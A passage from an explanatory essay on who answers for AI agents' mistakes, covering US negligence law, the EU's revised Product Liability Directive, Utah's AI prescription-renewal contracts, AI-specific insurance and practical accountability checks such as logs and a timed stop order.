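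For most injuries, the main question is whether the victim has to prove negligence. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), law professor Ryan Calo thinks US courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable if they see the technology as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Anat Lior, another law professor, adds that courts can sometimes infer negligence from the event itself, as when a driverless car runs a red light.

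Under a negligence rule, people harmed by an agent's mistakes could be worse off than if a person had made them. If a hospital's doctor is careless, the hospital usually has to pay even if it hired and supervised her well. An agent isn't a person and can't be negligent. If the hospital tested the agent as thoroughly as anyone could expect and it still renews a dangerous drug once in a million cases, the harmed patient may get nothing. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate standard if reasonable care can't remove the risk. Several US senators from both parties want to go further and impose civil and criminal liability on makers and users of advanced AI, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

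### The EU's new product liability rules

Europe is moving away from negligence for some of these harms. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, applies to products that enter the market from December 9, 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, and it expressly counts software as a product. (Free, open-source software from outside commercial activity is exempt.)

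An injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once she has made a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't, the court presumes the product was defective. It makes the same presumption after an obvious malfunction or a breach of mandatory safety rules. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

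Under the directive, a manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. This defense fails if the defect came from a software update under the manufacturer's control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. The manufacturer may still have a defense if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

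A manufacturer's liability to the victim doesn't shrink because a third party also made a mistake, so a vendor couldn't reduce what it owes a patient by blaming the doctor who approved the agent's prescription. The vendor also can't exclude its liability to the patient by contract.

The directive may offer very little protection against an office agent's mistakes, though. It covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and loss of private data. A patient could claim if an agent harmed her with a wrong dose. But if an agent wrongly refused a customer $20,000 for a damaged roof, she would have to rely on her insurance contract, because she lost money and the agent didn't damage the roof.

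The directive is also aimed at manufacturers rather than users. A hospital that buys an agent usually isn't a manufacturer, but it becomes one if it develops the agent for its own use or substantially modifies it outside the vendor's control and puts it into service. Product Law Perspective (2026) explains that agents already on the market stay under the old rules unless a later substantial modification brings them under the new ones. Early cases may therefore depend on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a substantial modification.

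### Utah's terms

Utah let AI renew prescriptions without limiting patients' legal remedies. In its contract with Doctronic, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy agreed that the state would not enforce certain licensing rules, but patients can still sue the company as before. Doctronic must cover any claims against the state agencies that arise from its work, and its final report must list any lawsuits and harm to users. The state's agreement with Legion Health also preserves liability and patients' remedies, according to the state's summary.

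One clause of the contract protects a doctor named as the prescriber on a renewal. The state won't discipline her under the listed rules if she relied on the AI, did nothing beyond being the named prescriber, and had no direct contact with the patient or another provider. This prevents one kind of moral crumple zone, in which she would lose her license for a decision she didn't make. But it also means the threat of losing her license no longer gives anyone a reason to be careful. The contract doesn't protect her from a patient's lawsuit.

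Keeping existing remedies helps patients only if those remedies work. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said it was unclear whether the company behind the AI would bear the responsibility that normally falls on the doctor who signs. Courts hadn't settled the question, mainly because no one had brought it before them.

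Doctronic has a malpractice policy for AI that it describes as the first of its kind. But its terms of service disclaim liability for the system, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). A court might not enforce the disclaimer. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), California's supreme court refused to let a hospital make patients waive negligence claims as a condition of admission, though Utah's courts don't have to follow that ruling. The simplest remedy would be for the state to make Doctronic drop the disclaimer, since a company insured against malpractice has little reason to deny responsibility for it.

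### Licensing the agent itself

Utah's AI is unlicensed and works under a contract that the state can end. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman et al., 2025) argues that the rules for medical devices fit autonomous clinical AI poorly. It suggests a more permanent arrangement, licensing the AI roughly as states license clinicians, with proof of competence, supervised practice, a defined scope and continuing oversight.

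A license would restore the power to withdraw permission, and this power would be stronger than it is for doctors because suspending an agent could remove every copy in the state overnight. That would quickly stop a fault shared by all the copies, but it could also leave hospitals without enough staff, so a regulator may hesitate to act. The license should therefore require hospitals to show that they can cope without the agent. It would also have to specify which updates require a new examination, and it wouldn't by itself compensate anyone harmed.

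### What insurance covers

Employers can't assume that their existing insurance covers an agent. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wording many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an "absolute" exclusion for some professional and management liability policies. It applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. An underwriter may exclude AI only because it has too little data to set a price, so an exclusion doesn't prove that agents are dangerous.

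Other insurers sell policies designed for AI. In 2025, some Lloyd's of London insurers began backing a policy from the startup Armilla that covers losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Under terms like these, a fall in accuracy from 95% to 85% could lead to a payment, but a mistake by an agent that is still 95% accurate might not. An employer that wants protection from rare, severe errors has to check that the policy covers them even when the agent performs as well as its tests predicted.

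A quoted premium is useful evidence because it reflects an outsider's estimate of the risk from rare, severe errors, and the insurer loses money if that estimate is too low. The claims office, for example, handles 50,000 claims a year, with 8 severe failures per million claims and a loss of $1 million for each failure. Its expected loss is $400,000 a year, so even an underwriter that made no profit would have to charge $8 a claim, which is all the office hoped to save. If underwriters ask for much more than the office's own tests imply, the office should find out why before going ahead.

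The limit on a policy matters as much as the premium. With those figures, a policy that paid up to $1 million a year would be too small in about 6% of years, if failures were independent. It would cover at most $1 million of the $30 million that the misread flood clause cost in a week.

Vendors often limit their liability too, commonly to a year's fees. An office that pays $100,000 a year for its agent would then recover at most $100,000 of a $1 million loss. Such a contract divides the loss between the two companies but, as a law firm quoted by PYMNTS points out, doesn't bind consumers or regulators.

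### Can a good record replace an answerable party?

One position is that even an excellent record doesn't justify giving an AI agent a person's role unless a named party will answer for its mistakes. There are good reasons for this. An agent with an excellent record will still fail sometimes, and the people harmed need someone to turn to. The record also covers only past performance, so testing has to continue after each update, and an owner with nothing at stake has less reason to do it.

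An absolute rule against using agents whose mistakes nobody will answer for goes too far. Suppose doctors cause 10 serious injuries per 100,000 prescriptions and an agent causes 2. Refusing the agent under this rule would mean accepting 8 more injuries. The case for using an agent is stronger where patients would otherwise get no care, as in Matthias's example of a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a pathologist.

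But such a choice should rarely arise, because whoever agrees to answer for mistakes will pay little if the record is as good as the vendor says. A vendor that advertises 2 injuries per 100,000 and refuses to pay for them gives the buyer reason to doubt the figure. A public fund can cover risks that no company can reasonably bear. The United States has compensated people for certain vaccine injuries this way since 1988, without requiring them to prove fault. The rule therefore works well as a normal condition of a handover, with exceptions where people would otherwise go without help.

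### Is it enough to make the deployer pay?

The opposite position is that regulators needn't examine the evidence if the deployer has to pay for every harm, because the deployer would then have every reason to run the right tests and knows its own work better than a regulator does.

The economist Steven Shavell explained in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that liability deters too little when the party responsible can't pay in full or is likely to escape a lawsuit. Both conditions apply to AI agents. A startup with $5 million can't lose more than that, so a $30 million failure costs it no more than a $5 million one.

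Mistakes that never lead to a lawsuit are an even bigger problem in a claims office. Suppose an agent wrongly refuses four claims of $200 and only one customer appeals. The insurer pays her the $200 it owed her and keeps the $600 it owed the others. Unless a court or regulator adds a penalty, the mistakes are profitable, and the insurer will find them only if someone makes it audit refusals.

Payment also comes after the harm, and money can't make up for some harms. Making the deployer liable gives it a good reason to gather evidence, but liability can't replace that evidence, especially where a single mistake could kill someone.

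### Showing that someone can answer

An organization should test its arrangements for accountability before a handover, just as it tests the agent.

| What it needs | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Logs | Pick ten decisions from eight months ago and reconstruct what the agent read, what it did, and which version and instructions it was using |
| A named owner | Ask staff who is responsible for the agent, and check that they all name the same person |
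| Power to stop the agent | Order a stop without warning on a Saturday night and time it |
| Means to pay | Compare insurance and reserves with the largest loss that one shared fault could cause |

The time limit for stopping an agent should depend on how much damage it could do. In the week after the storm, the agent that misread the flood clause was losing about $180,000 an hour. If the only manager with authority to stop it had been asleep for eight hours, it would have lost about $1.4 million.

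Logs have to be clear and complete enough for an outsider to use, because the injured person will seldom have any other evidence. In Europe, courts will now presume that a product was defective if the company fails to produce relevant evidence when ordered to. The logs should also record what human reviewers saw and how long they had, so that an investigator can tell whether a reviewer was careless or had too little time or information to do the job.

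If the named owner can't delay an update, pay for an audit or take work away from the agent, she could easily be blamed for mistakes she couldn't prevent. She should have those powers in writing, and the executive who can overrule her should have to sign each time he does.
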